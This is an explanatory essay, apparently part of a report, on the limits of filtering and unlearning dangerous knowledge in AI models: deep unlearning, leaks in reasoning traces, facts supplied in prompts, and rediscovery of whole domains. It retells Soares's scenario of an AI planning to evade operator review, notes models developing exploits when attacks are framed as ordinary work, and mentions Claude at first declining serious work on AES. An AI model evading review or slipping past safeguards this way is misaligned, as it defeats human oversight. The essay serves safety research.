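The largest model with a published comparison of this kind is Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has roughly 3 trillion weights. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot saw the model's hacking ability rise steadily during post-training, although the company hadn't set out to teach hacking. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in mid-training (further training after the main pretraining) and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed the security data from both stages and kept the general programming tasks.

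Moonshot tested the model on recently disclosed vulnerabilities in real software, giving it three attempts to develop a working exploit for each. The released model solved 81% of the tasks, and a version trained with the security data left in solved 90.5%. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Removing the security data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still achieved about five sixths of the other version's improvement over K3.

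This is good evidence that a developer can't hold a skill at its old level just by leaving it out of the later stages of training. General practice at programming and at working through long tasks apparently made the model much better at exploits too. But K3.1 Pro builds on K3, which could already develop some exploits, and leaving data out of later stages doesn't erase what the model learned earlier. The later training may have taught it to make better use of security knowledge it already had, so the result doesn't show that programming alone would have been enough. In that respect, K3.1 Pro is more like the chess models that learned to answer checks and then trained without those examples than like the ones that were never taught. To find out how much general programming contributes by itself, Moonshot would have had to filter the original pretraining data as well.

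The nine-point difference may also depend on the test. UK AISI and CAISI gave K3 a different set of 41 exploit tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 achieved full control in none of them, while the leading American models did so in 20. K3 passed a third of Moonshot's test, which required a similar result, so Moonshot's tasks were probably easier. When a model already solves nine tasks out of ten, the missing data has little room to make a difference, and harder tasks might reveal a larger effect.

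The Decoder also offers an explanation for K3's weak results that, if correct, would count against relying on general progress to supply the skill. A US official has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the output of Anthropic's Fable, whose classifiers block advanced questions about hacking. If the accusation is true, K3 learned programming from a source with most of the hacking missing, which could explain why it did much better on general tests than on exploits. But the allegation is unproven, and K3 may have lagged for other reasons.

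AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot aimed to avoid releasing weights that would push the frontier of hacking ability further. The company wasn't trying to remove the skill altogether. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, solved 85.7% of the same tasks. The removal therefore took K3.1 Pro from above the rival model to just below it. That fits the company's aim, but anyone who downloads K3.1 Pro still gets a very capable hacking tool.

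## Inferring withheld facts from what the model keeps or is given

A withheld fact can come back in one step if it follows from facts the model still has, whereas a withheld skill can come back gradually as the rest of training supplies it. Suppose a developer removes from a model the fact that Anna is Ben's grandmother but leaves in the facts that Anna is Clara's mother and Clara is Ben's mother. Anyone can get those two facts from the model and infer the removed one, and a model that reasons in writing can do the same. Removing the original fact more thoroughly wouldn't help, because the inference doesn't depend on any trace of it in the weights.

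### Cutting the supporting facts

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) defines a fact as deeply unlearned if it can't be deduced from what the model retains. Let *K* be the facts the model knew, *U* the facts that unlearning removed, and *R* a set of rules, such as "the mother of a person's mother is that person's grandmother". A fact *k* is deeply unlearned if it is not in Ω(*K* ∖ *U*, *R*), the set of everything that follows from the remaining facts by applying the rules until nothing new follows.

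To keep a model from inferring a withheld fact, the developer must remove enough supporting facts to block every derivation. In the example, removing either parent link is enough. In real families, a fact can also be derived through siblings, spouses and the same link stated in reverse ("Ben is Clara's child"), so blocking a single fact can mean removing more than ten others. The developer can usually choose among several sets of facts to remove, each containing no more than necessary.

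Wu and colleagues invented a network of 100 people, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts such as birthplaces, and 48 rules. They fine-tuned four models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights on the facts, then tried to unlearn 55 relationships, one at a time. Recall was the share a method had removed of a set of facts whose removal would stop the model from deducing the relationship. If there were several such sets, they used the one the method had come closest to removing completely. Accuracy was the share of the other facts that the model still knew.

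None of the four unlearning methods averaged 80% on both measures. The best result came from gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B, which lost 23% of the other facts at 80% recall. At the same recall, the two largest models kept over 80% of the biographical facts under gradient ascent, but only about 60% of the family relationships. Models lost very few other facts when they had to forget only the target itself.

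The test put these methods at a disadvantage because they trained only on the target fact. They could remove supporting facts only through accidental damage to related knowledge. A developer who knows which facts support the target can choose which of them to remove.

Nobody has a complete list of rules for inferring facts outside an invented family, so Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) used a stronger model as a judge in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* They tested 200 real facts for each of two models with 7 or 8 billion weights. After unlearning, they collected related facts that the model still affirmed, in chains of up to three links, and the judge rated how well these supported the target fact. One model had become unsure that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. It still affirmed that B+H was known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned Brookfield Place. Those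 facts allow a good guess about who designed the building, though they don't prove it.

Taking such chains into account lowered the measured effect of unlearning by at least 20% in most of the experiments. Some of the larger percentages mean little because the unlearning had hardly worked. In one such case, the score fell by 74%, from 0.027 to 0.007, on a scale where 1 is complete success. In a more informative case, NPO had worked fairly well and left most neighbouring facts intact, and the score fell from 0.69 to 0.59.

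### Choosing the cheapest cut

In September 2026, Wang, Niu and colleagues proposed a way to choose which supporting facts to remove (*Making LLMs Truly Forget*). Their method, DUMIC, asks the model about the subject of the target fact and follows the people, places and things in its answers to find chains of facts that lead to the other half of the target. It also reads candidate names from the model's internal activations, since the model may associate two people without mentioning both. Another model then discards chains that don't support the target, and DUMIC also drops any chain containing a fact the original model didn't know.

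The remaining facts form a network, and DUMIC looks for its minimum cut, the cheapest set of links whose removal breaks every route. The cost of removing a fact is the model's confidence in it, on the assumption that confidently held facts are more worth keeping. Suppose the model also knows that Anna is David's mother and that David is Clara's full brother, with these confidences:

| Fact | Confidence |
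|---|---|
| Anna is Clara's mother | 0.5 |
| Anna is David's mother | 0.6 |
| David is Clara's brother | 0.3 |
| Clara is Ben's mother | 0.9 |

Both routes from Anna to Ben end with "Clara is Ben's mother", so removing that fact alone would break them, but it has a weight of 0.9. Removing "Anna is Clara's mother" and "David is Clara's brother" also breaks both routes, and their combined weight is 0.8, so DUMIC selects those two. The developer then makes the model unlearn them together with the target.

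Wang and colleagues tested DUMIC on facts about characters in the Harry Potter novels, using models with 27 and 31 billion weights. For example, a model may forget that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but still know that Arthur is the father of both. The table shows results for unlearning 100 target facts using NPO with a retain term. The middle column measures how far unlearning broke the supporting chains, from 0 for no effect to 1 for every chain broken. The last column gives the share of questions about nearby, unrelated facts that the model answered as it did before unlearning.

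| Model and facts unlearned | Chains broken | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, targets only | 0.56 | 95% |
| Qwen3.5, targets and all supporting facts | 0.95 | 61% |
| Qwen3.5, targets and minimum cut | 0.88 | 89% |
| Gemma 4, targets only | 0.39 | 93% |
| Gemma 4, targets and all supporting facts | 1.00 | 20% |
| Gemma 4, targets and minimum cut | 0.58 | 84% |

Across five unlearning methods, unlearning the minimum cut changed 11–26% of nearby answers in Qwen3.5 and 5–16% in Gemma 4. Unlearning only the targets changed 5–15% in Qwen3.5 and 2–11% in Gemma 4. These figures exclude the supporting facts that the developer removes on purpose, most of which are also harmless. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by less than two points. Gemma 4's score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 81% to 59–74%, compared with 74–79% when only the targets were unlearned.

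The cut can block only the chains that the search finds. In Gemma 4, the search found 1,376 valid chains, while a search of a reference network built from the novels found 2,794. The method also worked less well on longer lists of targets. In Qwen3.5, the average score for broken chains fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200, which suggests that the method would do poorly on a domain containing thousands of facts. DUMIC relies on methods such as gradient ascent and NPO to remove the facts, so fine-tuning may well bring back the target and its supporting facts together.

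### Facts that no training document states

Both approaches assume that the model learned the supporting facts directly. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model can learn a fact that no single training document states but many together imply. They call this out-of-context reasoning because the evidence is spread across the training data and isn't in the prompt.

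They chose five cities, including Paris and Tokyo, and gave each a code name such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 examples per city that gave the city's distance or direction from known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. They then asked the model what City 50337 was, without showing it any distances or letting it reason in writing. Ten models trained this way named the right city 56% of the time on average. The models could also use what they had inferred. When choosing between a typical food of the city's country and foods from neighbouring countries, they gave the right one a 57% probability.

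Data like this would be very hard to filter. A classifier built to detect documents about Paris would be unlikely to flag one that gives the distance between an unnamed place and Sydney. A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning wouldn't help either, since the model makes the inference during training.

The results on four other tasks were uneven. Models trained on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could write its definition if it was simple, such as *x* + 14, but struggled with functions that combined multiplication and addition. They were only slightly better than the baseline at applying one hidden function to the result of another. Models trained on the flips of a biased coin rarely gave its exact bias with much confidence, but for 22 of 24 models, the probabilities they assigned were enough to tell whether the coin came up heads 70% or 80% of the time. When each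 example came from one of two functions and nothing in the data named either, the models did poorly, though better than chance.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both. They got similar results when they repeated one task with the open-weight model Llama 3. In that task, a model had to work out hidden zeros and ones after seeing only whether sums of them were odd or even.

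Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to piece together dangerous knowledge in this way, because doing so would require much more complex inferences. Today's models are far more capable, so that judgement may no longer hold. But the experiment made the task easier than it would be in practice, by giving the models thousands of examples about each hidden fact in nearly the same form. Ordinary training data would contain fewer hints, scattered among irrelevant documents.

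### Recall and derivation in written reasoning

A model that reasons in writing may derive a withheld fact from other facts, as with Anna and Ben, or recall one that it had stored but couldn't produce immediately. Unlearning may leave the fact stored, but a model that was never taught the fact would have to derive it.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate whether a model has stored a fact from whether it can recall it. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the fact appears, then had it complete the sentence or answer a question. They then asked about the fact without the article, in both directions and in different words. They counted a model as knowing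 the fact if it usually answered all four versions correctly.

The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% without written reasoning. Reasoning cut the failures to 11–12%. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and only 5–20% of those they didn't seem to have stored. Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model recall facts it has already stored.

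The choice of facts favoured that conclusion. Calderon and colleagues picked facts that were hard to guess and needed no chain of deductions, so the models had little chance to derive them. The results are therefore little evidence of how often reasoning would succeed with a fact that does follow from others. But they give developers a good reason to let an unlearned model reason before it answers when they test what it has forgotten. Reasoning helped most with facts from rarely visited articles, raising Gemini 3 Pro's recall of them by 20 points, compared with 11 for facts from popular articles. A test that allows only an immediate answer may therefore be especially likely to underestimate a model's knowledge of specialist facts.

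### Leaks in reasoning traces

A model's written reasoning, or reasoning trace, can contain a removed fact even when its final answer doesn't. Researchers test for this with R-TOFU, a 2025 benchmark that adds reasoning traces to TOFU's questions about invented authors. Maccoby and Wang (2026) report in *REDaCT* that the original R-TOFU study found that models treated with standard unlearning methods could state the removed facts in the trace and then give an evasive answer.

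In *GUARD*, Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on a reasoning model with 8 billion weights. The table gives their results after they made the model forget 5% of the authors. All scores run from 0 to 1. The first two measure forgetting, and the last measures whether replies to questions about forgotten authors were coherent and free of invented facts.

| Method | Forgetting in answers | Forgetting in traces | Quality of replies |
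|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Training on refusals | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| R²MU | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| GUARD | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.85 |

R²MU applies RMU's scrambling to the forbidden reasoning steps and adds a second loss to preserve mathematical reasoning. It removes nearly all the targeted content, but usually by destroying the reasoning. In Maccoby and Wang's tests, the R²MU model's reasoning broke down on 95–100% of questions about authors it had been trained to forget. In their example, the model repeats fragments of text indefinitely and never reaches an answer.

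Yan and colleagues' GUARD trains the model to write something coherent instead. Another model first rewrites traces that reveal facts meant to be forgotten, so that the traces express uncertainty and end in a refusal. The researchers then train a short string of artificial tokens that makes the original model reason this way when added to the prompt. Finally, they train the model to do the same without the extra tokens. The replies read naturally and the model remains good at general reasoning, but its traces still reveal a good deal more than its answers do. Asking for the facts over three turns lowered its forgetting score from 0.84 to 0.78 for answers and from 0.62 to 0.58 for traces.

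Maccoby and Wang's method, REDaCT, uses a small classifier to check the trace sentence by sentence, without changing the model's weights. At the first leak, the system deletes that sentence and everything after it, inserts a learned vector that steers the model towards a refusal, and has the model continue from there. No forgotten facts appeared in the final answers, and the forgetting score for the traces was at least 0.977. Yan and colleagues measured forgetting differently, so their scores aren't comparable with these. The checks added about 6% to the response time on questions about forgotten authors. But, as with other classifiers, anyone running a downloaded copy of the model can leave REDaCT out.

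These leaks look more like recall than derivation. The models had learned about the authors through fine-tuning, and in the leaking trace that Maccoby and Wang print, the model directly states one author's nationality and the title of a book. A derivation could be harder to catch. "Anna is Clara's mother" and "Clara is Ben's mother" are harmless on their own, and a classifier for statements about Ben's grandmother might pass both. Maccoby and Wang acknowledge that their detector may have trouble with leaks spread over several sentences.

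### Information supplied in the prompt

A user can also provide the missing facts in the prompt. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that this limits even perfect unlearning. They call it ununlearning when a prompt lets a model use knowledge it has lost or never had.

The paper illustrates the argument with animals. Suppose a model defines a cat as something with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger as a big, striped cat, and a zebra as something big and striped that gallops. A developer removes every trace of tigers. The model still has the concepts "cat", "big" and "striped", so a user can describe a big, striped cat, give it any name, and ask questions about it. This would also work on a model that had never read about tigers, which is the best result any unlearning method could match. To prevent this workaround, the developer would have to remove "big" and "striped"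 as well, and the model could then no longer reason about zebras.

Shumailov and colleagues did not test their argument experimentally, but it is supported by a test in *Deep Ignorance*, in which filtered models answered questions well once they had the relevant abstract. The argument is strongest when a short description is enough to supply what the model lacks. A user who can define a tiger in one sentence already knows what a tiger is, but someone who wants help with a whole science would have to find and supply a great deal of material.

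A model may fail to combine the facts it needs even when they are all in its prompt. Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of their training examples in GPT-3.5's prompt, and it essentially failed to identify the hidden cities, although fine-tuning on the same kind of data had worked. But they didn't let it reason in writing, and a current model that could might well calculate a city's location.

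Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers will also need to filter what goes into and comes out of a model. They don't expect filters to catch everything, because the same question can be harmless in one context and harmful in another, and a user can split a forbidden task into innocent parts. They also consider teaching the model that certain subjects are off limits, but the developer would have to foresee the harmful uses, and a refusal could show a user which of several recipes is the dangerous one.

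### Search tools and later training

Shumailov and colleagues count anything a model can retrieve as part of its knowledge. A search tool can return the removed fact itself, and it also weakens deep unlearning. Suppose a developer has removed the fact that Anna is Clara's mother, but the model still knows that Clara is Ben's mother. If asked who Ben's grandmother is, the model can search for Clara's mother and infer that Anna is his grandmother. The developer can't remove facts from the web, and the related knowledge that the model keeps helps it decide what to search for. Blocking searches for the target fact wouldn't be enough, because the model may need to look up only one of the supporting facts.

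Later training can restore the missing link in the same way. If new training data mention a birthday party for Clara's mother, Anna, a filter for statements about Anna and Ben will let the document through. The developer therefore has to check new data for the supporting facts as well as the target. Even that may not be enough, since further training in the hidden-city experiment taught finished chat models facts that none of the new examples stated. If the fact was unlearned rather than kept out from the start, training on unrelated text may also revive it. Developers therefore need to retest a removal after every update, even if it passed its tests when the model was released.

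## Whether a strong reasoner can rediscover a whole domain

A model can work out who Ben's grandmother is from two retained facts with one inference, but it would need thousands to recover a whole science, many of them building on earlier ones. Researchers argued about whether an AI could do this long before any AI could try. They mostly had in mind a powerful system built for one job, and they worried more about what it might work out for itself, especially about the people in charge of it, than about what users might ask it.

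### Proposals to limit what an AI thinks about

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to write about the dangers of advanced AI, listed "domaining" among the design principles for an AI that should carry out a single limited task without causing a disaster. He announced the list in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* (2022) and published it in an online novel, and a reader reposted it as *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*. Under domaining, the AI learns only what its task requires, keeps different subjects apart where it can, and runs most of its searches inside one subject. For example, an AI should not reason about its operators while it is designing a tool to move molecules. Yudkowsky thought that many of the threats come from reasoning across subjects.

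Two other principles on the list support this one. Under "whitelisting", the designer specifies what the AI may think about, instead of what it may not. Under "behaviorism", the AI doesn't model other minds in detail. The list gives aims but not methods. One reader of the announcement objected that a designer needs to know which features of a system, or of its training, would make it behave this way. Filtering, unlearning and removable modules are partial attempts to provide such features.

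People are the domain some safety researchers most wanted to leave out. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, give several reasons for building advanced AI that doesn't model human preferences or behaviour. The first is that the AI's work is easier to check. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city, and the planners like the result. If the AI knows about transport but not about people, a design that looks good probably is good. If it can also predict what planners approve of, the design may only look good. They compare this to a student who studies past exams instead of the subject, so that the marks become a worse measure of the student's knowledge as the student gets better at passing.

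They also expect bugs to do more harm in a system that models people. An error that makes an AI pursue the opposite of its goal is more dangerous if the goal is to satisfy human preferences than if it is to solve puzzles. A small change could also turn a system that models people accurately into one that manipulates them.

But Kumar and Garrabrant admit that such an AI would be hard to use. If it could prove any theorem but knew nothing about people, somebody would have to turn what people want into theorems. Knowledge about people is also hard to keep out, because even an abstract puzzle carries some information about whoever designed it. Avoiding human models would also rule out some kinds of oversight, since an AI that people regularly correct will learn about them from the corrections. Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that an AI should model people either very well or not at all, and that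 its developer should decide which at the start.

In Evan Hubinger's 2020 proposal for "STEM AI", the developer trains a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and uses tools that inspect its internal workings to make sure it isn't thinking about anything else. Hubinger thought such a model could be very valuable for problems like protein folding. It couldn't help make later AI systems safe, because that work involves thinking about people and AI. Hubinger also noted that a model restricted to permitted subjects could still build another model that thinks about forbidden ones.

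Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that an AI trained in a computer-generated world would be much less likely to model people. Language models, however, learn by predicting text that people wrote. To get the same result with a language model, a developer would have to filter out far more than a subject like virology, and the remaining text would still show how people write and what they care about.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

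The main objection to these limits is that a good problem-solver tends to find a way around them. According to the article *Nearest unblocked strategy*, if an AI's best option is X and its designers add a penalty that rules out X, its next-best option will often be very similar to X but just outside the penalty. If the goal is to make people happy and the designers forbid giving them heroin, the AI may find another drug with the same effect. Companies often respond to new laws similarly, by adopting practices that barely comply. The argument depends on three conditions, which hold to different degrees when the aim is to withhold a domain.

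The AI has to be searching for a way to reach a goal. A chatbot that declines in its first sentence isn't searching, but its user may be looking for wording that the safeguards don't block, and a jailbreak is often the nearest such wording. Models that work on long tasks do search. GLM-5.2 refused most malicious questions about cyberattacks but developed exploits when the work looked like an ordinary technical job, which shows how close the unblocked version of a task can be to the blocked one.

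The second condition is that there are too many options for the designers to check. The article contrasts this with tic-tac-toe, where forbidding the centre works because the designers can check all nine squares and confirm that no other square can replace it. Nobody can check everything that might substitute for a paper on virology.

Finally, the designers must be unable to define exactly what they want. In chess they can, because the rules define which positions are won, so they don't need to keep patching a list of bad moves. This condition matters less for withheld domains than for bad behaviour. Marosi and Antal could identify every position with a check and withhold every reply from training, yet their models still ranked the legal replies almost as well as fully taught models did. Even when an exact boundary keeps the excluded examples out of training, a model can still learn the same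 skill from the permitted ones.

The article recommends keeping an AI within a list of approved strategies, much like Yudkowsky's whitelisting. Exclusive unlearning roughly applies this idea to knowledge by keeping one domain and removing the rest. It left a medical model almost unable to do school mathematics, so restricting a model to an approved list may also remove the general ability that made it useful.

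### Deep Deceptiveness

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute takes the objection further in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023). He argues that an AI can reach a forbidden thought through steps that are all harmless and useful. He imagines an AI that sends experiments to a biology laboratory run by people and has been trained to stop any thought about deceiving its operators.

The AI notices that long sets of instructions cause long delays. This happens because the operators review long instructions before the laboratory acts on them, but training has suppressed the AI's thinking about that review, so it treats the delay as an ordinary technical obstacle. It looks for patterns in past delays, but its reasoning keeps breaking off. It then tries a method that has worked on other problems. It redraws the problem as an abstract network of points and weighted links and searches the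 network for a solution. The operators become points, and their tendency to check carefully becomes a weight. The search recommends waiting for a particular weekday and sending a dozen or so short requests first. The AI now has a plan for avoiding review, although it never had a thought that its training would have stopped.

Soares calls the story fanciful and doesn't expect real systems to think like this. The argument behind it depends on four premises, which can also apply to a withheld domain.

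One premise is that the forbidden conclusion is true and useful for the AI's task. In the story, avoiding review really does get the experiments done sooner. Soares suggests that designers could avoid the problem by making this false, so that deceiving the operators never helps the AI with its task. A developer who withholds virology cannot do the same, because the facts of virology will stay true.

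The argument also assumes that the safeguard detects the forbidden subject only in its familiar forms. Most of the evidence on language models fits this assumption. RMU and circuit breakers react to text that resembles their training examples, and GPT-3.5 worked out the identity of "City 50337" from distances that no filter for documents about the city would have caught.

Soares's third premise is that designers can't remove the general steps without crippling the AI. A model that couldn't simplify a problem, look for patterns or restate a question in other terms would be useless for research. This premise seems the most likely of the four to be true.

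The last premise, that the general steps are enough to reach the conclusion, is much less certain. The AI in the story can infer the rest from a record of past delays, but whether a model has similar evidence for a withheld domain depends on the domain. Chess models largely reconstructed replies to check from the rest of the game, whereas models of molecules got almost no help with ring-closing digits from the rest of their data.

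Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, commenting on a draft, asked why the AI's easiest way around the blocked thought would be a translation into networks rather than something much more mundane. Soares agreed that the question was fair. If mundane routes exist, weaker systems could find them, but developers would also probably see the failure earlier, in systems that can do less harm.

Soares also thinks an AI could in principle be kept from ever combining its steps in the forbidden way. Its designers would have to understand its reasoning well enough to approve the domains it thinks in, and people would have to review each clever new combination that suddenly makes its plans look more likely to succeed. This amounts to a form of domaining that needs many human reviewers, and current methods for inspecting models fall well short of what it requires.

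### What reasoning alone can't supply

The best reply to Soares is that much of what a domain contains doesn't follow from anything outside it, because it comes from measurements, accidents of history or practice. The table gives examples from harmless domains.

| Domain | What a model could work out | What it would have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | A legal reply to a check | The name of an opening |
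| Family relations | That Anna is Ben's grandmother | The year Anna was born |
| Rust | Why two parts of a program shouldn't change the same memory at once | That the package manager is called Cargo |
| Molecules written as text | That a ring of atoms has to close somewhere | That a digit marks the place |

A model that lacks the items in the last column may reason as well as any other. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (Cook, 2026) gives an example from mathematics. A couple of days after a mathematician used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to a famous conjecture, Cook asked Claude what most mathematicians had believed beforehand. Claude replied that no counterexample existed and that the problem was still open. A model can work out the counterexample by reasoning, but it has to be told that somebody found one that week.

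Hands-on skill is a special case because much of it was never in the training data, so filtering can't remove it. A bread recipe doesn't specify exactly how the dough should feel, and a model trained on every recipe lacks that knowledge as much as a model trained on none. If a dangerous task depends mainly on hands-on skill, this gap limits what any model can contribute, filtered or not.

Biology relies heavily on measurement. Nobody can deduce from chemistry textbooks which proteins a particular virus has. But reasoning can reduce the number of measurements needed by narrowing thousands of possibilities to a few worth testing. Measurements from outside a domain can also help, as the protein models trained without viral data showed.

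Withholding knowledge offers far less protection in mathematics and software. A theorem follows from its axioms, and a flaw in a program follows from the program's code and the machine that runs it. A model that has the code can guess at a flaw, run the program to check, and repeat this as often as its computing budget allows. Withholding should therefore work worst for cyberattack and best for domains in which each fact needs its own experiment.

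### Discoveries that no training text contained

In 2026, AI models produced results that could not have been in their training data because nobody had found them before. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents that was meant to withstand quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. Claude Mythos Preview found a symmetry in the underlying mathematics that nobody had exploited, which roughly halved the strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. The larger versions are still impractical to break, and nobody had deployed HAWK. Its designers withdrew it the next day, PostQuantum.com reported in September 2026.

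Anthropic also used the model to improve the best known attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. The weakened version scrambles the data seven times instead of ten, and the attack is still far too slow to carry out. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) adds a result related to the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of these points lie where the hypothesis predicts, and an unreleased Claude model raised that minimum to 67.2%. The table compares what the three results required.

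| Result | Effort by the model | Human guidance | How people checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK attack | About 60 hours and $100,000 | Project management by one researcher who wasn't a specialist in the field | Ran the code |
| Attack on weakened AES | About a week, a billion tokens of output and $100,000 | A few short messages | Several hundred hours of study |
| Zeros on the Riemann line | Two sessions and 31 million tokens of output | Mostly encouragement from a non-mathematician | Two mathematicians at Anthropic, two outside experts and a computer-checked proof |

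The best known discovery of the summer is the one that Cook asked about. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to move every point (*x*, *y*, *z*) to a new point. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space at each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial map can undo the first. The counterexample has three parts:

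- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so no map can undo it. Anyone can confirm this with a short calculation, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked it by computer within a day.

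The counterexample was much harder to find. The mathematician Terence Tao points out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that for a map like this, 1,299 separate terms of the determinant have to cancel, while a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. A brute-force search would therefore have been very unlikely to succeed. Tao then rebuilt the example from the simple fact that a product of three linear factors can be split into one factor and a pair in three ways, which is why the map sends three points to the same place.

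Humans contributed more here than in the other cases. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* identifies Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, as the person who used Fable 5 on the problem. According to Ramos and colleagues, the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* reports a mathematician's caution that the result took more than a one-line prompt.

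These results support Soares's claim that familiar steps can combine into something new. In the blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer points out that the HAWK attack contains no fundamentally new mathematics and only applies well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. The result on the Riemann hypothesis came from combining a recent series of papers with one from 2000.

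These results are weaker evidence that a model could rebuild a domain it has never learned. In the work on HAWK, the model had the published literature on cryptography and reviewed it at length before finding the attack. It took one difficult step beyond what people already knew. A model that had never learned cryptography would first have to invent the field's basic ideas. Each is probably easier to find than a flaw that experts missed for two years, but there are many more of them, and a mistake in an early one would undermine the later ideas that depend on it. The results also all come from mathematics, where reasoning and a computer are enough to make discoveries.

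A tester who accepts a filtered model's first failure as final could badly underestimate what it can rederive, because encouragement can help a model make progress after it has failed or refused to try. Claude at first wouldn't work seriously on AES, on the grounds that nobody could improve on the existing attacks. It changed course after a researcher wrote that models tend to think the problem is impossible and need a lot of prompting. On the Riemann hypothesis, it tried 650 ideas without success, then made progress after a request to try again. Anthropic notes that similar encouragement helped with the Jacobian conjecture.

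### Deriving general relativity from the physics of 1911

A direct test would withhold a whole body of knowledge from a strong model and see whether it could reconstruct it. Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, has proposed such a test for human-level AI, The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 in "'It's Soon'". Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity.

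General relativity suits the test because most of its ingredients were available by then. Physicists had special relativity and knew that all objects fall at the same rate. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers had measured a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory couldn't explain. In 1911 Einstein calculated how much the Sun's gravity should bend starlight and got half the value the finished theory gives. The system would therefore have to reproduce a few years of one exceptional physicist's reasoning, and it could check its answer against the drift in Mercury's orbit.

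If a system passed, Soares's fourth premise would look much stronger for knowledge that follows from what is already available. It still couldn't determine how fast distant galaxies are moving away from us, because astronomers hadn't yet made the measurements. A pass in physics would also provide little evidence about virology.

A failure to rediscover general relativity would be harder to interpret than a success. Far less text survives from before 1911 than a current model trains on, so the system might fail simply because it is a weaker reasoner than one trained on the modern web. Testers would also have to exclude every later document, including misdated scans and old books with modern introductions, since a single paragraph about curved space could reveal the central idea. Current frontier models can't be used for the test because their training data describes general relativity many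 times.

### What rederivation costs

A commenter on the online announcement of GRAM, the method that confines a domain to removable modules, asked whether it will remain useful once models can keep learning and rederive whatever they lack. The answer, given on behalf of Roland and colleagues, was that both GRAM and data filtering will. Its example is a user who puts a very large amount of virology in the prompt and has the model work from that. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can monitor the material and step in before the model produces anything dangerous. The model also has to process millions of tokens that it wouldn't need if it already knew the subject.

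This is a sound answer for closed models, but it deals with the easier case, where the prompt contains virology papers that are easy to recognise. A model that worked the subject out from general biology might write nothing that a monitor would flag until late in its reasoning, and in Soares's story the forbidden subject never appears in a recognisable form. The amount of reasoning would still be a warning sign, as Rathi and Radford argued for filtered models. A company can notice and limit sixty hours of work by several copies of a model, or a billion tokens of output. But customers now routinely run models for hours or days on legitimate projects, so length alone won't identify the few who are rebuilding a forbidden domain.

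Nobody monitors how open-weight models are used, and cost is the only remaining obstacle to rediscovering a domain. The cost of rediscovery may not be the one that matters, however. The HAWK attack took about $100,000 to find, while the fine-tuning that undoes a filter costs about $50 if suitable text is available. Anyone who has both the weights and the text will restore the domain by fine-tuning instead of having the model rediscover it. Rediscovery becomes attractive when the text is secret, hard to collect or not yet written, and in those cases a filter also has the least to remove.

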